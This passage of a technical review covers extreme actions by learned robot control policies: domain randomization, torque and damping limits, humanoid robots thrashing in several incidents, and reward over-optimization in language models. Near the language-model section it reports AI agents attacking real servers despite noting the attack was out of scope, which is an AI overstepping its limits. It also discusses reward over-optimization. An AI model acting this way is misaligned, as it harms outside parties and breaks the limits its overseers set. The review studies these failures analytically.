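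*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes an early demonstration in which a policy with memory was trained to push a puck across a table. The real arm succeeded in 89 percent of trials. When training used a fixed time between commands instead of a random one, success fell to 29 percent over 17 trials. OpenAI later used the approach to train a robot hand to turn a block and then to manipulate a Rubik's cube. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained small soccer robots with random delays of 10 to 50 milliseconds, varied friction and random pushes. Without the randomization and pushes, the real robots fell every step or two.

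These results show that randomization can determine whether a policy works on hardware, but they measure success, not the size of the commands. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) also reports some of the commands. Its policy swings up a pole on a motorized cart, using between −10 and +10 volts. The first version trained in a single exact simulator and worked there. In the laboratory, the voltage went from −6.5 to +9.1 in a fiftieth of a second, the wheel slipped, and the cart broke within two seconds. Adding moderate noise to the simulator produced similar violent switching.

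Xu and Tran added a low-pass filter to all later versions and tried different amounts of randomization. Of these, only the controller trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5 percent worked in the laboratory. Versions trained with four parameters, or all of them, varied by up to 10 percent failed, as did versions trained without randomization.

It is hard to credit randomization with the smoother commands because the filter also limits how fast the voltage can change. In each 0.01-second step, the filter moves the voltage one-thirtieth of the way toward the network's output. Even if the network switches from −10 to +10, the voltage changes by at most 0.67 volts in one step, or 67 volts per second. In the run that broke the wheel, it changed at over 750 volts per second. The filter alone would have prevented that violent switching, although the policy swung the pole up only when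 it was trained with randomization.

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, compared two policies without such a filter. They trained one with random physics, pushes and sensor noise, and the other with none of these. In an exact simulator, 88 percent of the robots survived the hardest trails without randomization, against 78 percent with it. On the real robot, however, policies trained without randomization caused strong vibrations and immediate falls.

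As in the delay example, a policy can look better in the simulator because it fits that simulator too closely. However, Jenelten and colleagues trained only one policy of each kind for the simulated comparison and did not measure the vibrations or test the noise separately from the physics.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of randomization used to train policies for a racing drone. Each policy flew the real drone three times for up to 12 seconds and repeated the flights in simulation. The last policy trained on ranges wide enough to cover two drones of different sizes.

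| Randomization | Gates passed, simulation | Gates passed, flight | Average speed, simulation | Average speed, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 8.8 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 8.5 m/s | 7.1 m/s |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 7.6 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 6.9 m/s | 6.4 m/s |
| Both drones | 42 | 31 | 8.6 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

Without randomization, the policy failed after a few gates. Ten percent randomization fixed this, and more mostly made the drone slower. The difference between simulated and real speed shrank from 1.4 metres per second at 10 percent to 0.5 at 30 percent, which made the most randomized of the three policies the most predictable, though also the slowest. The wide-range policy could fly both drones, whereas policies specialized for one drone crashed in nearly every simulated flight of the other.

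Some tasks need no randomization. Xu and Tran trained their separate policy for balancing the pole in one exact simulator, and on the real cart it still recovered from taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), a small drone flew level and stable without randomization, though it held its height less accurately. When the simulator is accurate and the task is undemanding, a policy may have enough margin to tolerate the remaining errors.

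Designers can also randomize the limits on commands. Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *No Eyes, No Problem*, trained a robot hand to rotate two balls by touch. The policy commanded movements faster than the real fingers could execute, so they limited how far each target position could move in one step, to between 30 and 100 percent of the distance at the joint's rated top speed. They chose the percentage at random for each simulated attempt and fixed it on the real hand. The variation should make a policy that relies on sudden movements fail during training, much as a random delay does. The trained hand averaged about 35 full rotations before dropping a ball, but again a limiter stayed on during deployment, so the smooth motion doesn't come from the policy alone.

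### Random torques instead of random parameters

Varying a simulator's parameters can imitate only certain kinds of error. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, point out that changing a parameter has the same effect as adding a torque to the unchanged simulator. For a single joint with inertia I, the simulator uses I·q̈ = τ, where q̈ is the joint's acceleration and τ is the motor torque. If the real inertia is 10 percent higher, the joint behaves as if

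I·q̈ = τ − 0.1·I·q̈.

The extra torque is proportional to acceleration. Randomizing damping adds a torque proportional to speed. Neither randomization adds a torque proportional to the joint's angle, as a spring would, no matter how wide its range.

Cha and colleagues therefore add a torque that a small, untrained neural network computes from the robot's state. The network gets new random weights at the start of each simulated attempt, so the policy trains against a different pattern of errors every time. The added torque can reach 50 newton-metres at each joint, and a similar force acts on the body. Half of the simulated robots get no perturbation, because otherwise the policy doesn't learn a proper gait.

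They compared this method with ordinary randomization and with an earlier method that adds random forces. All three methods used random delays of up to 10 milliseconds and the slope penalty from Chen and colleagues. The policies controlled TOCABI, the 100-kilogram humanoid from the earlier smoothness experiments. In the table, success is measured over 20-second attempts. The last two columns come from a separate test in another simulator, with a requested speed of 0.8 metres per second.

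| Training method | Success, training ranges | Success, ranges 10% wider | Speed, normal joints | Speed, springs in the joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% | 0.42 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% | 0.72 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random torque networks | 99.7% | 98.4% | 0.83 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

With ordinary randomization, slightly wider ranges raised the failure rate from 5.9 to 10.5 percent. The springs were a much bigger change. A joint only 11 degrees from its starting angle experienced 50 newton-metres of torque, the most the random networks could add. The new method still kept the robot walking at about half the requested speed. But the ordinary baseline was slow even with normal joints, so a better-tuned version might have done better.

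On the laboratory floor, the real robot walked and followed speed commands about equally well with policies from all three methods. Cha and colleagues then tested the policies on a gym mat 6 centimetres thick. The robot fell under all three policies trained independently with ordinary randomization. Under the policies trained with random forces, it sometimes crossed the mat and sometimes fell or veered sharply. It crossed under every policy trained with random torque networks.

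The robot also had different feet, each three kilograms heavier, and extra batteries on its body, so the soft mat may not have caused the falls by itself. The study shows that ordinary randomization can fail outside its ranges, even with a smoothness penalty. But it doesn't show that the policies produced extreme actions there, because Cha and colleagues don't report the size of the torques or the policy's gain.

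### A humanoid that slowed down

A policy can respond to unfamiliar terrain with caution instead of extreme actions. *Watch Your Step* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls a Unitree G1 humanoid and receives a height map of the ground around its next two predicted footholds. In training, the gaps between stepping stones were 10 to 20 centimetres wide and stairs were at most 25 centimetres high. The real robot then crossed a 55-centimetre gap and stepped off a 60-centimetre drop. It slowed down before both. Before the drop, it also lowered its body and put one foot forward to catch itself.

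What made it cautious? Heyrman and colleagues suggest that the policy was responding to uncertainty about the terrain, but they did not test this. Several features of the training could have contributed:

- Each height reading had random noise of up to 10 centimetres, and the whole map could be off by up to 5 centimetres. A robot that approaches an edge slowly has more time to correct a step when the map is wrong.
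- The reward penalized torque, joint acceleration and changes of command, and the simulators also varied the physics.
- The policy sees only two squares of ground, each 35 centimetres wide. A square in the middle of a 55-centimetre gap contains no place to stand, so the policy may have needed to get closer before the far side came into view.
- Slowing down may have paid off before the wider gaps in training. A network that continues this trend would slow down even more before a gap of 55 centimetres.

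The last explanation involves the same kind of extrapolation that can push a motor command to its limit. Whether the result is violent or cautious then depends on which trend the network continues. Retraining the policy without the map noise, without the penalties, or with the full height map would help distinguish between these explanations.

The observation also concerns the robot's speed, not its commands. Jumping off a 60-centimetre drop and landing safely probably takes large torques, so the policy may have approached slowly and still used full power at the edge. The observation comes from demonstrations, for which Heyrman and colleagues give no success rate. They did measure performance in simulation, where the policy covered 78 percent of the requested distance on a course of 35-centimetre gaps, also wider than those in training. Extreme actions in unfamiliar states are therefore not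 inevitable, even for a policy with no explicit reward for caution.

### Choosing the ranges

Randomizing too widely can make a policy worse. In his lecture notes, Lee warns that a policy trained across very different machines may choose actions that are safe on all of them, which makes it conservative even on the machine that matches the simulator's central settings. The gain of 0.54 that corrects errors slowly and the drone that loses speed, both described above, are examples. In the Crazyflie tests, too much randomization significantly degraded control, and the recommended range is 10 to 20 percent either way for mass, inertia and the motors.

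Ranges that are too narrow can also hurt performance. When Cha and colleagues varied the ranges for ordinary randomization, the error in forward speed was 0.20 metres per second with their chosen ranges, 0.27 with wider ones and 0.35 with narrower ones. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a smaller trade-off for a drone balancing a pendulum. Varying mass, inertia and motor response by 10 percent lowered the average reward during training from 428 to 398, but raised it from 440 to 643 in tests where the dynamics varied.

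Measuring the real machine first makes narrow randomization ranges safer. *Learning and Control in Physically Coupled Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested a pendulum on a moving board. With a 10-millisecond delay, the policy succeeded in 72 to 97 percent of simulated trials, depending on how the board moved, and longer delays lowered success. The paper attributes this robustness to accurate measurements, which allowed the ranges to be narrow and centred on the real values. If the measurements are wrong, a narrow range may exclude the real machine's values.

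### Conditions nobody varied

A range covers only the conditions that the designer thought of and the simulator can represent. Cha and colleagues note that many simulators don't allow changes to the softness of contacts during training, which leaves a policy unprepared for a gym mat. Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues had already varied softness in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021), where they trained a 30-centimetre humanoid on simulated ground of random softness and friction, with random slack in the motors. Without this randomization, the real robot failed more often, especially when balancing on carpet.

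Taylor and colleagues' robot also moved fairly calmly when it was failing in unfamiliar states, but they attribute this to a different part of the design. The network outputs how fast each joint's target should change, and the program adds up these changes over time. A sudden jump in the network's output therefore changes the target only gradually. When the network set the target positions directly, the simulated robot shook so strongly that it kept failing.

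Varying sensor readings in training can also prepare a policy for some failures. Deshmukh and colleagues fixed up to six of the hand's twelve pressure sensors at "touch" or "no touch" for a whole simulated attempt, so that the policy wouldn't depend too heavily on any one sensor. But varying friction, mass and touch readings would not prepare a humanoid for being switched on with its feet off the ground.

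The bicycle robot's developers had not anticipated how seasonal changes would alter the look of the trail. The robot finds the trail with a camera, and a separate network labels which parts of the ground it can ride on. Training had included random errors in these labels. On 8 April, the robot covered a median of 77 metres on the lower trail before falling. By 24 April, the trees had new leaves, and flowers and patchy shade had changed the look of the ground. The network wrongly marked 12 percent of the ridden path as impassable, up from 3 percent, and the median distance fell to 25 metres. Before the next outing, the team recorded new footage, retrained the labelling network and changed how the map filled in missing areas. The median on the lower trail then rose to 74 metres.

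## Incidents with physical robots and the limits placed outside the policy

On 19 July 2025, Cix Liv posted a video of a humanoid robot that hung from a crane and thrashed its arms and legs until the crane fell over. Liv works for REK, a company that stages robot fights. He blamed human error, saying "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". If he is right, the policy was acting in a state that its training had probably never covered.

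Reports of the incident disagree on basic facts. Futurism identifies the robot as a G1, the smaller of two humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree, and couldn't tell whether the clip was a publicity stunt. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, and Knutsson (2025), in *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears*, both call it an H1, the full-size model, but Knutsson places it in a factory in China and says the crane only nearly collapsed. Unitree didn't answer Knutsson's request for comment. Liv later wrote that the robot could still walk, which makes a permanent hardware fault less likely.

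### How a balance policy could run away in mid-air

Nobody has published the policy or the robot's sensor readings, so any detailed account is a reconstruction. The simplest one starts with an error that the robot can't correct. A standing robot that tips forward can press its toes down, and the ground pushes it back. A hanging robot gets no such push when it moves its feet, so the tilt remains.

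A constant tilt alone would produce a constant command, not a growing one. But many humanoid policies also receive their own previous action as an input. Suppose a policy has learned

a_t = e_t + 0.9·a_t−1,

where e is the tilt in radians. On the ground, a tilt of 0.1 (about 6 degrees) disappears within a few steps and the command stays small. In the air the tilt persists, and the commands run 0.1, 0.19, 0.27 and so on toward 1. They pass 0.9 after 22 steps, which is less than half a second at fifty commands per second.

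This explains a command that climbs to the limit, but thrashing also requires reversals. These could come from the missing load. A leg that carries the body is hard to move, while a free leg accelerates much more for the same torque. Suppose the policy corrects half of a joint's error at each step on the ground, and the same command moves the joint five times as far in the air. Then

e_t+1 = e_t − 5·(0.5·e_t) = −1.5·e_t,

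so the error changes sign and grows by half at every step. An initial error of 0.1 drives the command to its limit in 0.16 seconds, after which the command alternates between full force one way and full force the other. A foot sensor that always registered some load in training could add an arbitrary command on top, as the untrained tilt reading did for the arm.

The closest laboratory support comes from Christmann and colleagues, who observed that ordinary policies produced bursts of oscillation when a four-legged robot was lifted off the ground. But violent movement in a video doesn't prove that the commands were extreme. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1*, a robot supplier's operating guide, lists a torque of 360 newton-metres for the H1's motor. Even a tenth of that would bring the foot of a free leg to about 2.7 metres per second in a fifth of a second, assuming the leg weighs 10 kilograms, is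 0.8 metres long and moves like a uniform rod, and ignoring gravity.

Hanging a robot is also normal practice. MYBOTSHOP recommends starting the H1 on a protective frame and lowering it until its feet touch the ground before switching on the walking controller. Liv's explanation is, in effect, that a policy was run before the feet touched the ground. This is plausible, but how the policy was trained is unclear from the phrase "full body policy", and nobody has reported repeating the test with the feet on the ground.

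### Other incidents and the causes people gave

A similar video had appeared on Reddit in May 2025. It shows an H1 suddenly flailing while hanging in a Chinese factory, as two engineers dodge its arms. heise's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt, that one of the engineers switched the robot off, and that the cause was "probably an error in the code". OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the incident to an "auto-correction system" and badly tuned rebalancing algorithms. Neither names a source for its explanation. Badly tuned rebalancing could occur in a learned policy or a hand-written controller.

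In February 2026, a G1 humanoid lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, thrashed on the ground and kicked a man in the nose. Landymore, in *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*, quotes Eren Chen, who shared the footage and blamed a reinforcement-learned policy trained to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". Chen says he works for Booster Robotics, a competing humanoid maker. Landymore adds that other G1s often, but not always, thrash when they fall.

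Even if Chen is right, this failure would differ from the one Liv described. A stand-up policy trains with the robot lying on the ground, so the thrashing would be extreme action inside the training distribution, rewarded because the simulation had no people near the robot.

The cause is even less clear for a humanoid that kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand in Shaoxing on 7 September 2026, then aimed a second kick that the operator dodged. According to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026), the developers blamed either a failure in the control system's feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor. A bad enough sensor reading will make even a correct controller kick. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) attributes the robot to the Chinese Academy of Sciences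 and reports that it was supposed to mimic human movements.

People disagreed about why a robot grabbed a student during a performance in Xi'an in 2026. A staff member called it an AI program malfunction, while the company that supplied the robot blamed radio interference from drones. An outside researcher thought a motion-control anomaly was more likely, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*.

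### What a video can't settle

No one has shown publicly that a learned policy was responsible in any of these cases. Liv's statement is the most useful, because he helped run the test and admitted a mistake, but it is one sentence, and the news reports that repeat it add no independent evidence.

Besides a faulty sensor, conflicting commands or a wrong setting outside the network could explain an incident. MYBOTSHOP warns that the H1 can jitter if a user's program starts before the robot has entered its development mode, because the built-in controller keeps sending its own commands. According to the model card for *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, which controls a newer Unitree humanoid, the number that converts network outputs into joint movements, called the action scale, is stored in a separate file. If that scale is wrong, the robot won't behave as the policy did in testing.

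A log could separate these causes if it recorded the sensor readings, raw network outputs, joint targets and measured torques on one clock. A reading that jumps before the robot moves suggests a sensor fault. If the readings are accurate and the network's output still swings from limit to limit, the policy is the more likely cause.

Viral videos also can't show how often policies fail this way. heise notes that most malfunctions during development never become public, and a robot that goes limp when something fails makes a dull video. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a clip of a sprinting robot that ran past the finish line at top speed, hit a padded wall and fell in a shower of sparks. The clip spread because it was funny, and the cause may have been too little braking rather than too much force. These incidents show that humanoids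 sometimes thrash dangerously, but they are weak evidence of the cause.

### Limits between the network and the motors

On most walking robots the network doesn't set motor torque directly. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple controller turns the target into torque many times between one network output and the next:

τ = K_p·(p_target − p) − K_d·v.

Here p is the joint's angle and v is its speed. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring, and the second resists the joint's motion more strongly as its speed increases. Engineers can place limits at several points in this chain.

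Torque limits cap τ, and position limits keep the target within the joint's range. Both protect the machine more than the people around it. A failed policy can still alternate between the largest permitted torques in either direction, and joints often have a very wide range. MYBOTSHOP lists the forward and backward range of the H1's shoulder as −2.87 to +2.87 radians, nearly a full circle, so an arm can hit someone without exceeding its position limit.

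A stricter limit sets each target relative to the joint's current angle. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, use

p_target = p + β·a,

with a between −1 and +1, in a method called HoST that teaches a G1 to stand up. Suppose K_p is 100 newton-metres per radian and K_d is 4. If the network could choose any target, one that lay 1.5 radians away would produce 150 newton-metres. With β = 0.25, the spring term can't exceed 25 newton-metres, whatever the network outputs. The joint can't drive itself faster than 25/4 = 6.25 radians per second either, because at that speed the brake cancels the spring.

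This limits the joint's force and speed but not its final position. If the network continues to output +1, each new target is further along, and the joint keeps turning until it reaches a stop.

A small β from the start would make it hard for the policy to discover how to stand up, so HoST begins with a large β and shrinks it during training. The policy receives β as an input, so it can adjust its actions to the current scale. Huang and colleagues then removed the bound in simulation. In the table, roughness is the total joint movement between successive control steps, and lower values mean smoother motion.

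| Version | Roughness, starting on the ground | Roughness, starting on a platform |
|---|---|---|
| Full HoST | 2.90 | 3.39 |
| Without the smoothness penalty (L2C2) | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| Without the shrinking bound | 9.52 | 11.65 |
| β fixed at 0.25 | 2.75 | 3.17 |

Without the bound, the robot could still learn to stand, but Huang and colleagues describe its movements as "excessively violent", with hard impacts and rapid bouncing. On a slope, its feet travelled more than five times as far after it had stood up as they did with the bound. The bound had a far larger effect than the smoothness penalty in these tests. A fixed β of 0.25 made the motion slightly smoother, but the movements looked less natural, and the robot used a lot of energy under disturbances.

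These robots started from the kinds of terrain they had trained on, so their violent motions again occurred inside the training distribution. Huang and colleagues attribute the motions to high torque limits and the large number of motors. On the real G1, they tested the smoothness penalty but kept the bound in every version. The bound alone was not enough, since the robot stood up in only 11 trials without the penalty and in all 20 with it.

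### Adding up actions over time

In the design from Taylor and colleagues, the network outputs how fast each joint target moves, which limits sudden changes instead. Their network ran 64 times a second. At that rate, if the output can reach 2 radians per second, each output moves the target by at most about 0.03 radians. A network that flips between +2 and −2 at every step barely moves the joint, but one that stays at +2 moves the target by a radian in half a second. Integrating the output therefore suppresses the effects of high gain much better than those of steady saturation.

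Integrating the network's output to produce a target can cause the same trouble as a filter added after training, because the target lags behind the output. Taylor and colleagues avoided this by training with the integration in place and feeding the resulting targets back to the network. When they added a second integration, treating the output as an acceleration, the robot could no longer learn complicated movements.

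The evidence that integration kept the 1.5-kilogram robot's movements calm in unfamiliar states is video footage, without counts or measured torques. When the robot begins to fall, it continues its planned motion instead of catching itself, so calm movement doesn't mean it can recover.

### When the position controller produces the jolts

The spring formula can produce a very high torque from an ordinary target. If a foot gets stuck on an obstacle, the joint can't reach its target, so the torque stays high.

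Sood, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *DecAP* (unrelated to the DeCap method for humanoids), found signs of this on a four-legged Unitree Go1. They trained one policy to output joint torques and another to output joint angles, both on flat ground without pushes. On the real robot, they added the torque policy's output to that of a weak position controller that followed the second policy's angles. They then had the robot cross scattered wooden boards.

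During normal trotting, the torque policy supplied about 70 percent of the total torque. On the boards, the measured torques changed abruptly while the torque policy's output stayed smooth. Sood and colleagues infer that the position controller was generating "drastic torques" as it drove the joints toward angles suited to flat ground. The robot recovered and crossed the boards with the two policies combined, but fell with the position policy alone.

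The torque policy suggests that learned policies don't always become extreme as soon as the state is unfamiliar, although the team clipped its outputs for safety, which may have removed some peaks. A learned policy also set the position controller's targets, so the network was partly responsible for targets that no longer suited the ground. HoST's relative targets would have capped the spring torque here, because the distance to the target is at most β when the network sets it.

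The experiment also shows that the size of a position command means little without the spring stiffness, K_p. Sood and colleagues found that with a weaker spring, the position policy set targets well beyond the intended joint angles, while the actual joint movements stayed about the same. Producing 20 newton-metres at a stationary joint takes a target 0.2 radians away if K_p is 100, but 1 radian away if K_p is 20.

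### Damping stops

All of these limits leave the network in control. A damping stop disconnects it by setting K_p to zero, which leaves

τ = −K_d·v.

The torque now always opposes the motion. The motors' mechanical power is τ·v = −K_d·v², which is never positive, so they can only remove energy from the movement. This holds in every state, including those training didn't cover, as long as the speed sensors and motors work.

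Damping does not hold the robot up. On the H1, a two-button combination on the remote triggers damping and the robot sinks to the ground, so MYBOTSHOP tells operators to keep the workspace clear. A damping stop suits a robot on a frame better than one walking beside a person, who could end up underneath it.

It also depends on someone pressing the buttons in time. In the reconstruction of the July incident, the commands reached their limits in 0.16 seconds, faster than a person can react. An operator can lose the remote, as happened in Shaoxing. An automatic stop could react to excessive joint speed within a few control steps. A simpler safeguard against the mistake Liv described would be software that blocks a full-body policy from starting until the foot sensors or leg torques register the robot's weight.

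## Whether the pattern carries over to language models and other agents

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, have no motors, but developers also train them with reinforcement learning. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. An agent built on such a model also writes commands that other software executes, for example to run code or send an email.

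For a language model, an extreme action could mean putting nearly all its probability on a single output, so that it gives the same answer almost every time. It could also mean taking a drastic step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting files or attacking a server. Both differ from a motor torque command of +1, which is the end of a continuous scale. No command lies halfway between deleting a database and leaving it alone, and near-certainty is often correct, as when someone asks what two plus two makes.

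A drastic step can also become likely over many decisions even when it is unlikely at each one. An agent with a 1 percent chance of taking such a step at each decision has a 63 percent chance of taking it at least once over 100 independent decisions.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites two real cases from 2026. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets after reasoning that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that one factor may be training that rewards what a model's rules forbid. But these cases don't look much like a robot thrashing on a crane, because attacking a server takes skill.

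### Variables that the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has prominently argued that when any system optimizes an objective that depends on only some of the variables, it will often push the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited and every attribute has a minimum. A robot then maximizes an objective that contains only some of the attributes.

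If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The feed's value to its designers is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16, and no attribute can go below zero. If the objective counts only revenue and engagement and the robot raises both equally, the total climbs to 20 when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, below where it started, as diversity and well-being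 reach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that an attribute reaching its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". A second theorem gives the conditions for harm. Roughly, large changes in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough. The person's utility then eventually drops below any given level, whichever attributes the objective includes. Diminishing returns can create these conditions, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while the losses elsewhere keep adding up.

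A variable goes to a limit when moving it there serves the objective or frees resources that do. Leaving the variable out of the objective isn't enough, as the singular arc in Liberzon's example showed. So although bang-bang control looks like an instance of the argument, because a reward without an action penalty leaves out torque, that omission alone doesn't explain the extreme torques.

An objective can also be wrong because it includes something it shouldn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a task with an intermediate goal on the way to a final one, and a reward that gives slight credit for the intermediate goal. The policy with the highest average reward then stays at the intermediate goal, because reaching the final goal leads to a very long period with little reward.

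The main objection to applying the theorems to unfamiliar states is that they describe situations an optimizer has already worked on. A trained policy with fixed weights doesn't optimize anything in a new state. The argument therefore supports the claim that policies take actions at the limits of their range in states they trained on, but not that they become extreme in states they never visited. It supports both claims only when optimization itself leads to unfamiliar situations, where nobody has checked the objective.

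Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The robot can hold the missing attributes fixed, or the person can regularly replace the objective with one that covers what currently matters most. Under further assumptions, either remedy guarantees an improvement on the starting state, and combining them leads to the best possible state. The person has to replace the objective quickly relative to how fast the robot changes the world. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this research with other proposals to limit how hard a system optimizes.

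### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term *capability misgeneralization* for a policy that acts incompetently outside its training distribution. If Liv's account of the thrashing humanoid is right, the thrashing is an example. In *goal misgeneralization*, by contrast, the policy stays competent but works toward something other than the intended goal. For example, one agent had learned to collect keys to open boxes. In its test levels, it efficiently collected many keys, most of which were no use for opening boxes.

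*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes this to features that correlate with reward during training but not later. As long as collecting more keys means opening more boxes, training can't distinguish an agent that pursues keys from one that pursues open boxes. The arm's sensor stuck at one value posed a similar problem, but there the data left only a meaningless weight undetermined, whereas here they don't determine which of two sensible goals the agent learns.

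With goal misgeneralization, the arm would move smoothly to the wrong angle, with good damping. Measurements of saturation and gain would look normal, and a smoothness penalty wouldn't help. Greater competence can make the problem worse, because an agent that plans with a biased model of the reward will make better plans for the wrong goal as its model of the world improves. For this reason, the 2021 paper suggests that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than incompetence.

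*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the phenomenon for any learning system, not just reinforcement learning, and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A robot that can't balance in mid-air does not meet that condition.

### A penalty for leaving the starting point

A language model doesn't start reinforcement learning with random weights. It has already learned to predict text from a very large collection, a stage called pretraining, and usually to imitate good answers as well. To keep it near this starting point, designers often subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximizes

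E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), with KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)·log( π(y)/π₀(y) ).

Here y is an answer, π₀(y) is its probability before training and π(y) is its probability now. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which plays the same role as the imitation term in TD3+BC.

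*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the objective, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the same form appeared in control theory in the 2000s, in work by Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen.

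Suppose a question has three possible answers. Answer A starts with a probability of 0.70 and earns a reward of 0. Answer B starts at 0.29 and earns 1. Answer C starts at 0.01 and earns 3 because of a grading error, though its true value is 0.

| β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 41% | 47% | 12% | 0.47 |
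| 0.5 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.04% | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |

With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of C against A by e³, or about 20. With β = 0.25, it multiplies them by e¹², or about 163,000, so a weak penalty makes a rare answer nearly certain. As in the content feed, the true value first rises and then falls.

The penalty fails because it is limited even when the policy concentrates entirely on C. Putting all the probability on an answer that started at 0.01 incurs a penalty of β·log(100), which is 1.15 when β is 0.25, while C's reward is 3. The penalty is larger for answers that started out rarer. If C had started at one in a million, the same β would have limited it to about 1 percent. An answer that starts at zero stays there whatever its reward.

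The formula also has a direct link to motor control. Suppose an arm can choose only −1 or +1, each with a starting probability of one half, and the rewards for the two commands are r₋ and r₊. Its average command under the best policy is

tanh( (r₊ − r₋) / 2β ).

The smooth action cost from bang-bang control theory led to the same curve. But a language model may assign nearly all its probability to a mild answer, whereas a tanh policy near a limit always outputs an extreme action.

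### When the reward model is wrong

A grading error like the one on answer C can come from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training a chatbot to score well on such a model can reinforce answers that the model mistakenly scores too high. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons used for training. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to supply the "true" scores. They trained smaller models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices in between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then used the smaller models to select among 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 new questions.

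Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(K, log M),

where K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model and M is the number of comparisons. The best choice of K is therefore about log M, apart from an adjustment for how well comparisons carry over between questions. A smaller K leaves gains unused, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6, and raises its square root by only 40 percent. Hence 500 times as much data buys a fairly small amount of extra room.

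The measured gains fitted this square-root-logarithmic curve closely. For the smallest model, the curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for growth with log M and 80.3 percent for growth with √M. The team selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, so the experiment is better evidence for the limit set by the data than for the outcome of any particular training run.

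*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and decline in methods that learn directly from comparisons, so the problem can occur without a separate reward model.

The standard experiment is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true scores and trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate it. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed

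R = d·(a − b·log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, which puts the peak further out.

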